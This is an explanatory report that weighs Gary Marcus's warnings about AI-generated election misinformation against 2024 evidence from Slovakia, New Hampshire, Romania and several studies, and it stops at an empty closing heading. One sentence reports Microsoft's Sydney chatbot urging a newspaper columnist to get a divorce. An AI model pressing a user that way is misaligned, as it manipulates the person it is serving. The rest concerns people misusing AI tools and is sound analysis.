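# Gary Marcus's warnings about AI-generated election misinformation and what happened in 2024

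## What did Gary Marcus predict about AI and elections, and how firmly?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of current artificial intelligence. Between December 2022 and September 2024 he repeatedly warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) would let propagandists mass-produce political falsehoods and damage elections, above all the US presidential election of November 2024. After the votes, Meta, the Alan Turing Institute and academic researchers found that AI fakes had been used, but in modest volume and with no measurable effect on results.

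Marcus writes about AI as someone who has worked in the field, not as an opponent of the technology. In his September 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he describes learning to code at eight, writing a doctoral thesis on how children learn language, and selling his own AI company, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber. For about a decade he wrote mostly on technical questions. According to his testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he turned to policy in February 2023 because Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market after it produced messages urging a newspaper columnist to get a divorce.

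Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common.

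### The cost argument

Marcus set out his reasoning in an essay on his Substack newsletter within weeks of ChatGPT's release. His argument starts with how a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text. It predicts which words are likely to come next, which Marcus calls "autocomplete on steroids" in GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT all it’s cracked up to be?*. Nothing in the process checks whether the resulting sentence is true. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, Marcus gave the example of a fluent explanation of why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk.

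This is a defect for most users, but Marcus argued that it isn't one for propagandists, who want plausible falsehoods and do not mind if they contradict one another. A computer can also run the process automatically, thousands of times over, which pushes the cost of producing disinformation towards zero.

Marcus wrote that Russian troll farms, which pay staff to post under false identities, had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 election, whereas anyone could now own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000. Two months later, in *Two frightening things before breakfast*, he reported that his figure for the model had been wrong "by three orders of magnitude" and that the true price was about $500. His evidence was an experiment by David Rozado, who had found that ChatGPT's answers leaned left and wanted to see what it would take to make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI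 model, lean right.

One price buys a model that the purchaser owns, and the other pays for retraining an existing model. Neither compares directly with the troll farms' $1 million, because an influence operation also has to run accounts and find an audience. The figures support the claim that the *writing* had become nearly free. Much of the later dispute is about whether writing was ever the expensive or difficult part.

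Marcus based his argument that quantity matters on a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about a Russian propaganda method it called the "firehose of falsehood". Kahn (2023), in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech...*, explained in Fortune that the propagandist aims less to persuade people of any one story than to overwhelm them with lies and half-truths, until they lose trust and believe their friends over experts. The method relies on volume and doesn't require consistency, so it suits a machine that writes quickly but unreliably. Kahn added that foreign operators could now use AI to produce fluent prose in languages they barely knew.

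In December 2022 Marcus thought the first effects had already appeared. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because users were posting so many wrong ones. The Stack Overflow case is decent evidence that people would flood a website with machine-written errors, but it is weaker evidence about propaganda because, as Marcus noted, the programmers were mostly not malicious.

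### From a "tidal wave" to a "train wreck"

In the December essay, Marcus wrote that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation", but he made no forecast about any particular election and mentioned only the one in 2016. The reprint, Marcus (2022), in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, is dated 12 December. In the February post, he went further and called the implications for "future elections" profound, without naming one.

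In an interview published on April 5, *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), Marketplace asked Marcus for his most immediate concerns, and he replied that "the 2024 election is going to be a train wreck". He described fake news stories that looked as if they came from real publications, with photographs and several paragraphs of text, in enough variants to "completely flood the zone". He feared that people would end up believing nothing. He conceded that harms of this kind are hard to measure, and that misinformation might already have risen without anyone knowing.

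In the Fortune article, published three days later, Marcus said it was "hard to see how" AI-generated misinformation "will not become a major force in the next election". Kahn opened the article with an example from Chicago. On 27 February 2023, the eve of the city's mayoral election, a Twitter account only days old posted a recording, probably made with voice-cloning software, in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings. Thousands of people saw the post before the account deleted it. Vallas lost a runoff in April, though Kahn reported that the clip was not thought to have had much influence on the result.

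Many people shared Marcus's alarm. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, who expected "a tsunami of misinformation" but added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. Others disagreed beforehand. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told Kahn that humans had already written so much misinformation in recent presidential elections that language models might make no noticeable difference, and he did not expect 2024 to look significantly different from 2016 or 2020. He worried more about a single voice clone released at a key moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* is by researchers who had predicted, in earlier writing, that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. Experts were therefore divided, and a rival forecast could prove more accurate than Marcus's.

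### What he told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In his opening statement he predicted "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" and said "Outsiders will use them to affect our elections". He added that democracy itself was under threat. *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech* (Marcus, 2023), published in TIME, has the same wording. Marcus gave no year and no quantity beyond the comparison with all of human history. He also did not estimate how large the effect would be or say whether it would change who won.

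Marcus used the word "elections" once in almost three hours, in the opening, although the questions that followed gave him several chances to be more specific. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use language models to predict voters' opinions and then steer their behaviour. Altman answered that this was a significant area of concern, pointing to "an election next year". Marcus talked instead about chatbots that might shift people's views directly, perhaps without anyone intending it. Senator Amy Klobuchar then raised false information about polling places. Her staff had got ChatGPT to draft a tweet sending voters to a made-up address. Altman addressed the problem directly, while Marcus spoke about transparency and about unreliable machine-written news undercutting local papers. Much later, while arguing that existing law had gaps, Marcus said that a foreign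 actor "might make billions of pieces of misinformation". That number, the largest in his testimony, was part of a hypothetical about liability rather than a forecast for a campaign.

Marcus (2023) did not use it in his written answers to senators a month later, *Replies to Senate Queries*. He listed automated misinformation and state-sponsored disinformation among the risks, and asked for AI systems to be licensed and watermarked so that harms could be traced to their source.

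He was blunter on television on the evening of the hearing. In PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* (2023), he said bad actors would likely be able to make "essentially infinite amounts of misinformation at zero cost", leading to an era in which "nobody trusts anything". He also described the liar's dividend, without using the term, as a problem for courtrooms, where people would deny real evidence by calling it made up. That morning he had told the senators about a lawyer who was already seeing defendants do this.

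Marcus also prepared a demonstration for his Senate appearance, which he left out of his spoken opening and later recounted in *Taming Silicon Valley*. In a few minutes, a friend used ChatGPT to write a story about space aliens conspiring with Congress to keep humanity on a single planet. The story included leaked memos, invented officials at the FBI and the Department of Energy, and fabricated quotations from Elon Musk about "extraterrestrial sabotage" of SpaceX. Marcus called the example tongue-in-cheek. It shows how quickly a novice could get polished, detailed nonsense, but it doesn't test whether anybody would read the story or believe it.

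Marcus also gave the senators a separate warning, that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions". He cited a then-unpublished experiment by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell, in which participants wrote with the help of a language model that had a built-in slant. Their own views could shift towards that slant, often without their noticing. This can happen without a published fake, a foreign enemy or even a false sentence, so counting deepfakes cannot confirm or refute the warning.

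### The statements side by side

In 2024 Marcus began to describe the warning as fulfilled. In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, a Substack post from some months before the book came out, he quoted that morning's Washington Post on deepfakes threatening elections around the world and commented that this was "exactly as I warned". He cited the December 2022 essay as one such warning about elections. That is a generous reading, since the essay mentions no future election, and the April 2023 interviews would have supported his claim better. The Post passage also described only a threat and confusion in the political debate, and did not report that a fake had changed an election result.

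He wrote the post the day after he finished checking the copy-edited manuscript of *Taming Silicon Valley*, so the book's forecast was also written well before its publication in September. In the post, he cited a faked recording in Slovakia's 2023 election and a cloned Joe Biden voice in New Hampshire, and made his last prediction for the year.

| Date | Statement | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | Marcus, Substack essay: society is "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation" | Nearly certain about volume; no election and no date |
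| February 2023 | Marcus, Substack post: the implications for "future elections" are "profound" | Flat assertion; no particular election or effect |
| 5 April 2023 | Marketplace: "the 2024 election is going to be a train wreck" | Firm and dated; "train wreck" left undefined |
| 8 April 2023 | Kahn, in Fortune: "hard to see how" AI misinformation "will not become a major force in the next election" | Firm and dated; the most specific about effect |
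| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, testimony: "Outsiders will use them to affect our elections" | Certain about use; no year and no size of effect |
| 16 May 2023 | PBS News Hour: an era where "nobody trusts anything" | Firm about trust; no date |
| 2024, before September | Marcus, Substack post: events are unfolding "exactly as I warned"; "our elections are under siege" | Declares the warning borne out |
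| September 2024 | Marcus, book: "a safe bet" that many 2024 elections "will be influenced in one way or another" by AI propaganda | Very confident about very little |

He attached no numerical probability to any of these predictions. His confidence is high throughout the table, but what he predicts changes, and his most confident prediction about 2024 is also the one that commits him to the least. He was still as alarmed as before. A few pages earlier in the same book, he wrote that fair elections "may become a thing of the past", though he now used "may" instead of "is going to be".

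### Four claims, and which of them events could refute

Marcus's warning contains four claims: that people would make AI fakes for elections (use), that the fakes would flood the debate (volume), that they would affect results (outcome), and that people would stop believing anything (trust). He usually didn't separate them, which is natural in an interview but makes the warning hard to score as a whole.

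Marcus's prediction that people would use AI for election misinformation is easy to check, and it was very safe. The Vallas recording appeared before either of his April interviews, so by then he was predicting only that people would continue what they had already started.

Marcus did not specify how much AI-generated misinformation he expected. He warned of a "tidal wave" without defining its size, and "essentially infinite" described how much the tools could produce, not how much people would post or see. Still, if AI-made material turned out to be a small part of the misinformation in circulation, it would be hard to call the result a tidal wave. He also said that misinformation is difficult to measure, which weakens any confident claim that the wave came or that it didn't.

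The claim about outcome varies most with the wording. "A major force in the next election" is imprecise, but if investigators could find no material effect from AI fakes, that would count against both it and "train wreck". The Senate sentence is weaker, because to "affect" an election might mean changing the winner or merely giving the campaigns something to deny. "Influenced in one way or another" is practically impossible to disprove, since one robocall would satisfy it and Marcus had already cited one when he wrote the words. Close races make the claim harder still to test. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute noted in Kahn's article that studies disagree about whether false stories persuade anybody, but that even a marginal effect could decide a tight contest. Someone defending the outcome claim can therefore nearly always appeal to an effect too small to detect.

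Marcus's prediction about trust is the least precise. "Nobody trusts anything" will never be literally true, but if it means that trust will fall, surveys should show people doubting genuine news more than before, and politicians should find it easier to dismiss real recordings. Researchers can look for both, but Marcus did not say how far trust would fall, or by when.

Marcus wanted platforms to ban misleading automated content, AI companies to watermark their output, and Congress to outlaw the making of misinformation at scale. By his own account in 2024, he got almost none of it. "We waited too long," he wrote in the henhouse post, and not one law had passed. That account makes it harder to defend his predictions by saying that his warnings led people to avert the harm. It also implies that the 2024 elections came close to a test of what he expected to happen if governments did nothing,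 though it leaves out whatever the AI companies and platforms did on their own.

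## How much AI-generated misinformation appeared in the 2024 elections?

People made AI fakes for the 2024 elections, as Marcus said they would. The technology magazine WIRED kept a list of known cases from around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed all 78 entries on the list and judged whether the person who made each item meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI.

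By that test, 39 of the 78 were not deceptive. Candidates and their supporters were behind 22 of the entries, and in 19 they seemed only to want better campaign material. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive entries were financial scams featuring politicians, leaving 35 entries worldwide that involved political deception.

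The true number was surely higher than WIRED's count. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED may have missed many cases, but they point out that the German Marshall Fund, which began its own list in September 2023, listed only 133. However, both lists include only cases that someone had identified, so they would tend to miss the same ones.

By May 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). The 112 included every national election since January 2023 and those still to come in 2024, so the count of 19 could still rise. The count does not show how many fakes appeared, since one was enough to put a country on the list.

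Many more people tried to make pictures of candidates than these lists suggest. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the company's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US vote. One user could have made dozens of these requests, and many may have been jokes. Anyone Meta refused could also try another company's generator. Still, no law required Meta to refuse these requests, and such refusals may partly explain why fakes were scarce in 2024.

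### How many fakes went viral

Another CETaS study, from September 2024, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined, as Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. The study covered June and July, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

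Twenty-seven cases in three major elections is a small number, but it leaves out fakes that fell short of the researchers' threshold for "viral" and fakes that nobody confirmed as AI. It also doesn't measure how many people saw each fake. One fake recording of the Labour politician Wes Streeting got more than a million views on X, according to the BBC. CETaS also depended on other people to notice the fakes first. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that the centre had monitored published material about AI in the British campaign.

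The third report, in November, covered the US presidential election. CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation there than in the year's earlier votes (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*). The most common type was the smear, a fabricated video, image or recording of a candidate doing or saying something scandalous. The researchers also found invented celebrity endorsements, networks of automated accounts with signs of links to Russia and China, and fake American news outlets that Russian and Iranian networks used to spread AI-made stories.

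Some of the US material began as parody, including a fake video of Harris that Musk reposted without saying it was a parody. Such reposts are a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's coding. They classified parodies as not deceptive, but a video made as satire can become deceptive before most people see it.

CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three of the most prominent US deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris video all belonged to well-known Americans with right-leaning views, and none showed signs of automation. The video's spread peaked after Musk reposted it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three news organisations and a fact-checker were among the ten accounts that did most to spread it, though they clearly reported it as fake. Marcus had expected propagandists to win by producing endless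 variants, but in these cases a few people with large followings spread a single file widely.

In all three reports, CETaS researchers also warned about a loss of trust. In May they saw early signs that voters were confused about which content was real. In September they found voters mistaking legitimate political material for AI output, and Sam Stockwell, the lead author, told Carter of a "persistent erosion of confidence in what is real and what is fake". During the British campaign, one candidate's profile picture looked edited with AI, so a rumour spread that the candidate did not exist, which led to online abuse of the candidate.

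These observations fit Marcus's fourth claim, but they are mostly anecdotes. They show that some voters were confused, without showing how many or whether the number was growing. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) also lists hype about AI threats, alongside the threats themselves, as a possible cause of lost trust. If so, warnings as loud as Marcus's may have contributed slightly to the loss of trust he warned about.

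### What share of the misinformation was AI-made

Meta reported that AI content made up "less than 1%" of fact-checked misinformation on its apps during election periods in the US, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, the European Union, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil.

The AI share of fact-checked items provides little evidence of how much AI misinformation circulated or how many people saw it. Suppose that people post 10,000 false items during a campaign and fact-checkers have time to rate 500. Four of the 500 are AI-made, so the AI share is 0.8%. Among the 9,500 unrated items, the share could be 0.1% or 5%. Now suppose that one of the four AI fakes got five million views, while every other rated item got 10,000. AI content would then account for about half of all views of the rated items, but the published figure would still be 0.8%.

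Clegg counts only AI items about elections, politics and social topics, but he compares them with all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably includes other subjects, such as health hoaxes. This would make the percentage smaller. He gives neither total. Meta also had an interest in the result, since it owns the platforms and sells itself as an AI company. The figure could still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it.

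Other counts give higher shares of AI-generated content, though cheap fakes were still far more common. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, collected examples of misinformation about the US election, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes were seven times as common in it as AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project's *Experts*, published as Americans went to the polls, reports that about 44% of the examples were real images, quotations or other content taken out of context. If the two figures describe the same collection and the same kind of item, about 6% of the examples were AI-generated. In India, one fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

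The largest independent counts come from X, where volunteers write corrections called Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if users with different viewpoints rate it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts that had received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to classify the notes, it found 6,024 posts (7.3%) whose notes described the content as AI-generated. The sample covers all of 2024 but includes posts on every subject from around the world, so these figures are not specific to elections.

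*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined only images and video, using notes on X up to January 2026, including notes that were never shown publicly. Among the images, 60.2% were real but miscaptioned, 23.3% were edited and 16.3% were AI-generated. For video, the AI-generated share was 12.8%. Edited and miscaptioned items together outnumbered AI-generated ones by about five to one for images and nearly seven to one for video. The AI-generated share rose over the period, so it was probably lower in 2024 than these totals suggest.

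Both teams found that AI fakes got more than their share of attention. Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% for likes, reposts and replies in its month. AI images were on average 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the posts they studied. Counting items therefore understates how much AI material people saw. But if X is any guide to Facebook, the difference is far too small to turn Meta's 1% into a large share.

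Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, ran AI detectors on 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024, with about 2.5 million images, whether or not anyone had complained about them. For images, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each one was AI-generated. For text, they trained a smaller model on human tweets from 2020 and machine-written imitations. They classed 12.3% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated.

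An eighth of all election images is a large share, but Chen and colleagues counted all AI content, including harmless memes and illustrations, and did not check whether any of it was false. The text figure is also uncertain. Nearly all tweets in the collection were human-written, so if the detector wrongly flagged just one human tweet in a hundred, most of the 1.4% would be false alarms. It could also have missed machine-written text unlike the samples it was trained on. The data end five weeks before election day.

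| Count | What it covers | Period | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg | Misinformation rated by fact-checkers on Meta's apps | Major elections of 2024 | Under 1% |
| News Literacy Project, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute | Known misinformation about the US election | 2024 campaign | One AI item to seven cheap fakes |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Posts on X with a helpful note, all subjects | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
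| Chrysidis and colleagues | Images and videos on X with any note calling them misleading | Up to January 2026 | 16.3% of images, 12.8% of videos |
| Chen and colleagues | All election posts collected from X, true or false | July to September 2024 | 12.3% of images, 1.4% of texts |

The percentages differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. None supports the idea that AI-generated falsehoods far outnumbered the rest. Marcus's argument about cost concerned text written by language models, but text had the smallest share in the only study that measured it separately.

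Kapoor and Narayanan tested the cost argument more directly. For each of the 39 deceptive items on WIRED's list, they estimated what it would cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. WIRED had listed one video as AI-made, but its makers had hired a stage actor.

This is good evidence that AI had not made a new kind of lie possible. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's warning, which was about volume. Making a thousand fakes by hand at $300 each would cost $300,000, while making them with AI would cost almost nothing. AI therefore saves a propagandist a great deal on a thousand clips but very little on a single damaging one, which is what nearly all the known cases from 2024 involved.

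### Covert campaigns

Bulk production should have appealed most to influence operations, which need a steady supply of posts for their fake accounts. Meta took down about 20 new covert networks in 2024, and Clegg reported that they had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI. He added that Meta identifies these networks by how their accounts behave, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote the posts. That is a sensible way to catch them, but it gives Meta little reason to measure how much of the writing was AI-generated.

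Meta also saw only part of what the operators did. Clegg said that several had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that fictitious videos about the US election that American intelligence agencies linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news sites, had largely stopped posting its links on Meta's apps before the vote. Yet of the foreign operations that the US Justice Department disrupted in September 2024, Doppelganger made the clearest use of AI, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Meta's low figure may therefore partly reflect its success in keeping such campaigns out, and it does not show how much AI-generated misinformation appeared on the platforms they moved to.

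According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS found a campaign on X that used an AI-enhanced software package to create fake profiles, write their posts, and have them like and repost each other's content. This is much closer to the kind of operation Marcus had in mind than a celebrity deepfake is. But it was only one campaign, and CETaS treated it as an early sign of what might come.

### What nobody could count

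Most of these figures depend on somebody recognising AI content, and people are bad at that. ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation, found in *Disconnected from reality* that social media users posting about the US election misjudged whether content was authentic 52% of the time. Detection software isn't dependable either. Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors got steadily worse at recognising AI images as the generators improved.

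The fakes that people recognise are likely to be the least convincing. Drolsbach and colleagues report that AI misinformation was less believable than other misinformation, but a fake that fooled every volunteer would not have received a note calling it AI. Text is the hardest to identify because it has no visual flaws, such as a sixth finger or an odd shadow. A fact-checker can show that a paragraph is false without learning that a chatbot wrote it.

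Counts of social media posts also miss private messages and phone calls. In India, Meta helped set up a tipline where WhatsApp users could submit audio or video they suspected was fake, but such a service receives only what users choose to send. The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire came by telephone.

Researchers also need data that social media companies increasingly withhold, and CETaS asked for a law giving trusted researchers access to it. Without that access, outsiders rely on incidents reported in the news, which depend on what editors find interesting. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that comprehensive data on election deepfakes do not exist for 2025 because news coverage fell.

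Some uses of AI in elections produce no fake content to detect. At a session described in EDMO's *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections*, Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council pointed to the growing use of language models to analyse voter data and target campaign messages, which may be true.

These gaps leave more room for doubt about text than about images and videos. For AI fakes to have equalled cheap fakes in the US election, the News Literacy Project would have had to miss six of every seven AI fakes and no cheap ones. That is hard to believe for viral images and videos, which thousands of hostile strangers examine, but it is quite possible for anonymous posts and comments, and nobody has the data to rule it out.

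## Did AI fakes change any result, and why was their effect limited?

Few AI fakes went viral in 2024, but even one would have mattered if it had decided an election. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus wrote that Slovakia's 2023 election "may have turned owing to deepfakes", and that someone had cloned Joe Biden's voice to try to keep New Hampshire voters at home.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovaks voted on 30 September 2023. Robert Fico, who led the Smer party, promised to end military support for Ukraine. His main rival was Michal Šimečka of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. Two days before the vote, a recording spread in which Šimečka seemed to describe buying votes in Roma villages. According to IPI's *Fake voices of Europe*, it also mentioned money that the journalist on the call, Monika Tódová, had supposedly taken to influence the election. The conversation never happened.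 *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign* (Sybera, 2023) describes a second fake, in which Šimečka seemed to call for higher beer prices.

Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and prominent supporter of the Kremlin, posted the Tódová recording on Telegram on 28 September. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard it. Tódová told The Dial, in *How to Deepfake an Election*, that she had thought it too silly for anyone to believe. She and Šimečka quickly denied it, but Slovakia bans media discussion of election news just before a vote, which made the denial harder to spread.

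People suspected the recording had swayed the election mainly because the result was a surprise. An exit poll had put Progressive Slovakia ahead of Smer by 23.5% to 22%, according to Brussels Signal's *Slovak liberals and their EU allies went to bed with a dream* (2023). Smer won by about 23% to 18%.

However, an exit poll surveys people who have already voted. If the recording had won people over to Smer, the poll should have included them, so the gap between the poll and the count needs another explanation. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest that distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters. The poll also underestimated Hlas, a third party, by almost three points, but Smer by only one.

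Marcus described Šimečka as "the leading candidate", and some polls had him ahead. But the race had been close for months. A July poll by AKO (2023) put Smer at 18.1% and Progressive Slovakia at 15.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

The size of Smer's lead also counts against the theory. Slovaks cast about three million votes, so a five-point lead is roughly 150,000 votes. To produce it, the recording would have had to switch about 75,000 people from Šimečka to Fico, which is probably most of its known audience. Much of that audience seems to have been on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where few people would have voted for Šimečka anyway. The real audience may have been larger, because the recording also spread by private message and chain email.

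Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, doubted that the fakes had worked. In a news report held in the AI Incident Database, he said his party's own analysis suggested that the party had been better at winning undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. His party lost and had a motive to blame the fakes, so his doubt carries some weight.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, by contrast, that the recording helped Fico by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, though it describes this analysis as speculative for lack of data. To change the result through turnout alone, the recording would have had to bring out about 150,000 extra Smer voters, twice the number who would have had to switch parties.

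De Nadal and Jančárik argue that Fico could have won without the recording, though they don't measure its effect either. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election rigging. Many had also long felt an affinity with Russia. The recording may have changed some votes, but there is little reason to think it changed enough to decide the election.

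### New Hampshire and Romania

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice. It told them that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans and that they should save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, sets out how the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls.

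Kramer wrote the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the audio with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The rest of the operation used older methods. He hired an automated calling firm, gave it a list of likely Democratic voters, and had the calls display the phone number of someone running a campaign for Biden. The firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 that evening.

Biden was not on the ballot but won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). Even if every call had kept a different Biden supporter at home, he would have lost fewer than 9,600 votes in a race he won by a wide margin. Fortune (2024) reported an interview in which Kramer cited that margin to deny that he had suppressed turnout.

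The margin was too large for the calls to have changed the winner, but they may have kept some voters at home. Turnout figures can't settle whether they did. The Concord Monitor (2024) ranked combined turnout in the two parties' primaries as the fourth highest in the state's history, but a record Republican vote drove the total, and Kramer had targeted Democrats.

The legal outcome was mixed. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that its existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices, and in September it fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the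 national party had not sanctioned it. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence of whether the calls worked. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay that sum or the FCC fine.

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The ruling referred in general terms to the improper use of AI, but the published evidence concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and undeclared funding. The case did not depend on a deepfake.

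### Why more fakes did not mean more influence

Some researchers had argued before 2024 that AI fakes would have little effect. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier cited Marcus as one source of the view that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation. They accepted that AI would make misinformation easier to produce, but denied that people would therefore consume much more of it.

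Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that extra misinformation matters only if people want more than they can already find. False stories were plentiful and free before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation, and they tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. The researchers also compared countries. The same conspiracy theories are available online almost everywhere, but they are more popular where corruption is worse, which suggests that demand explains more of the difference than supply.

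A falsehood also has to reach people. Their attention is limited, so using a language model to write more stories does not necessarily bring more readers. In New Hampshire, AI replaced a human impersonator only in making the recording, which cost $150. Kramer still needed a calling firm and a list of voters, expenses that Marcus's cost argument left out.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better fakes would be more dangerous. Photoshop had made convincing fake images possible for decades, but propagandists often didn't use it because a real photograph with a false caption was enough. AI can also help journalists produce better work. The researchers estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more, because people see far more reliable news.

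The three authors acknowledged that much of this evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media. De Nadal and Jančárik object that a small group of believers can still have a large political influence, as the American conspiracy movement QAnon did. They also point out that studies of public websites miss private messaging, and that people in low-trust countries such as Slovakia probably see more misinformation than the reported averages.

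A later study, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), partly answers the point about private messages. It cites an analysis of two million WhatsApp messages from India. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, or about 1%. Two million messages is a tiny part of Indian WhatsApp traffic, but the analysis provides at least some evidence from the kind of channel that critics said nobody was checking.

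Simon and Altay add a third obstacle, which is that voters are hard to persuade even when a message reaches them. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American campaigning, which found an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. Another experiment showed about two million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In a third study, researchers removed political adverts from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on those users' views of the candidates.

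These are strong studies, but they tested ordinary campaigning. A voter who ignores 754 adverts might still react to a recording of a candidate confessing to a crime, or to false instructions about when to vote. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that large amounts of AI-written propaganda would change many minds, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of a single well-timed fake.

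Politicians can reach millions of people without AI. In December 2023 Fortune reported that 57% of Republicans believed Biden had not legitimately won in 2020, a falsehood Trump had promoted since before ChatGPT was released. The poll cannot show how many of them believed it because of Trump, but no AI fake from 2024 is known to have been so widely believed. Simon and Altay quote the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur, who said of election misinformation in India, "We have plenty coming from politicians".

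AI fakes and politicians' lies can overlap, because politicians can give the fakes a larger audience. Harabin did this with the Slovak recording, and in August 2024 Trump shared images, some of them clearly AI-made, implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that politicians can pass on a deepfake while claiming to believe it is real.

### Which forecasters did better

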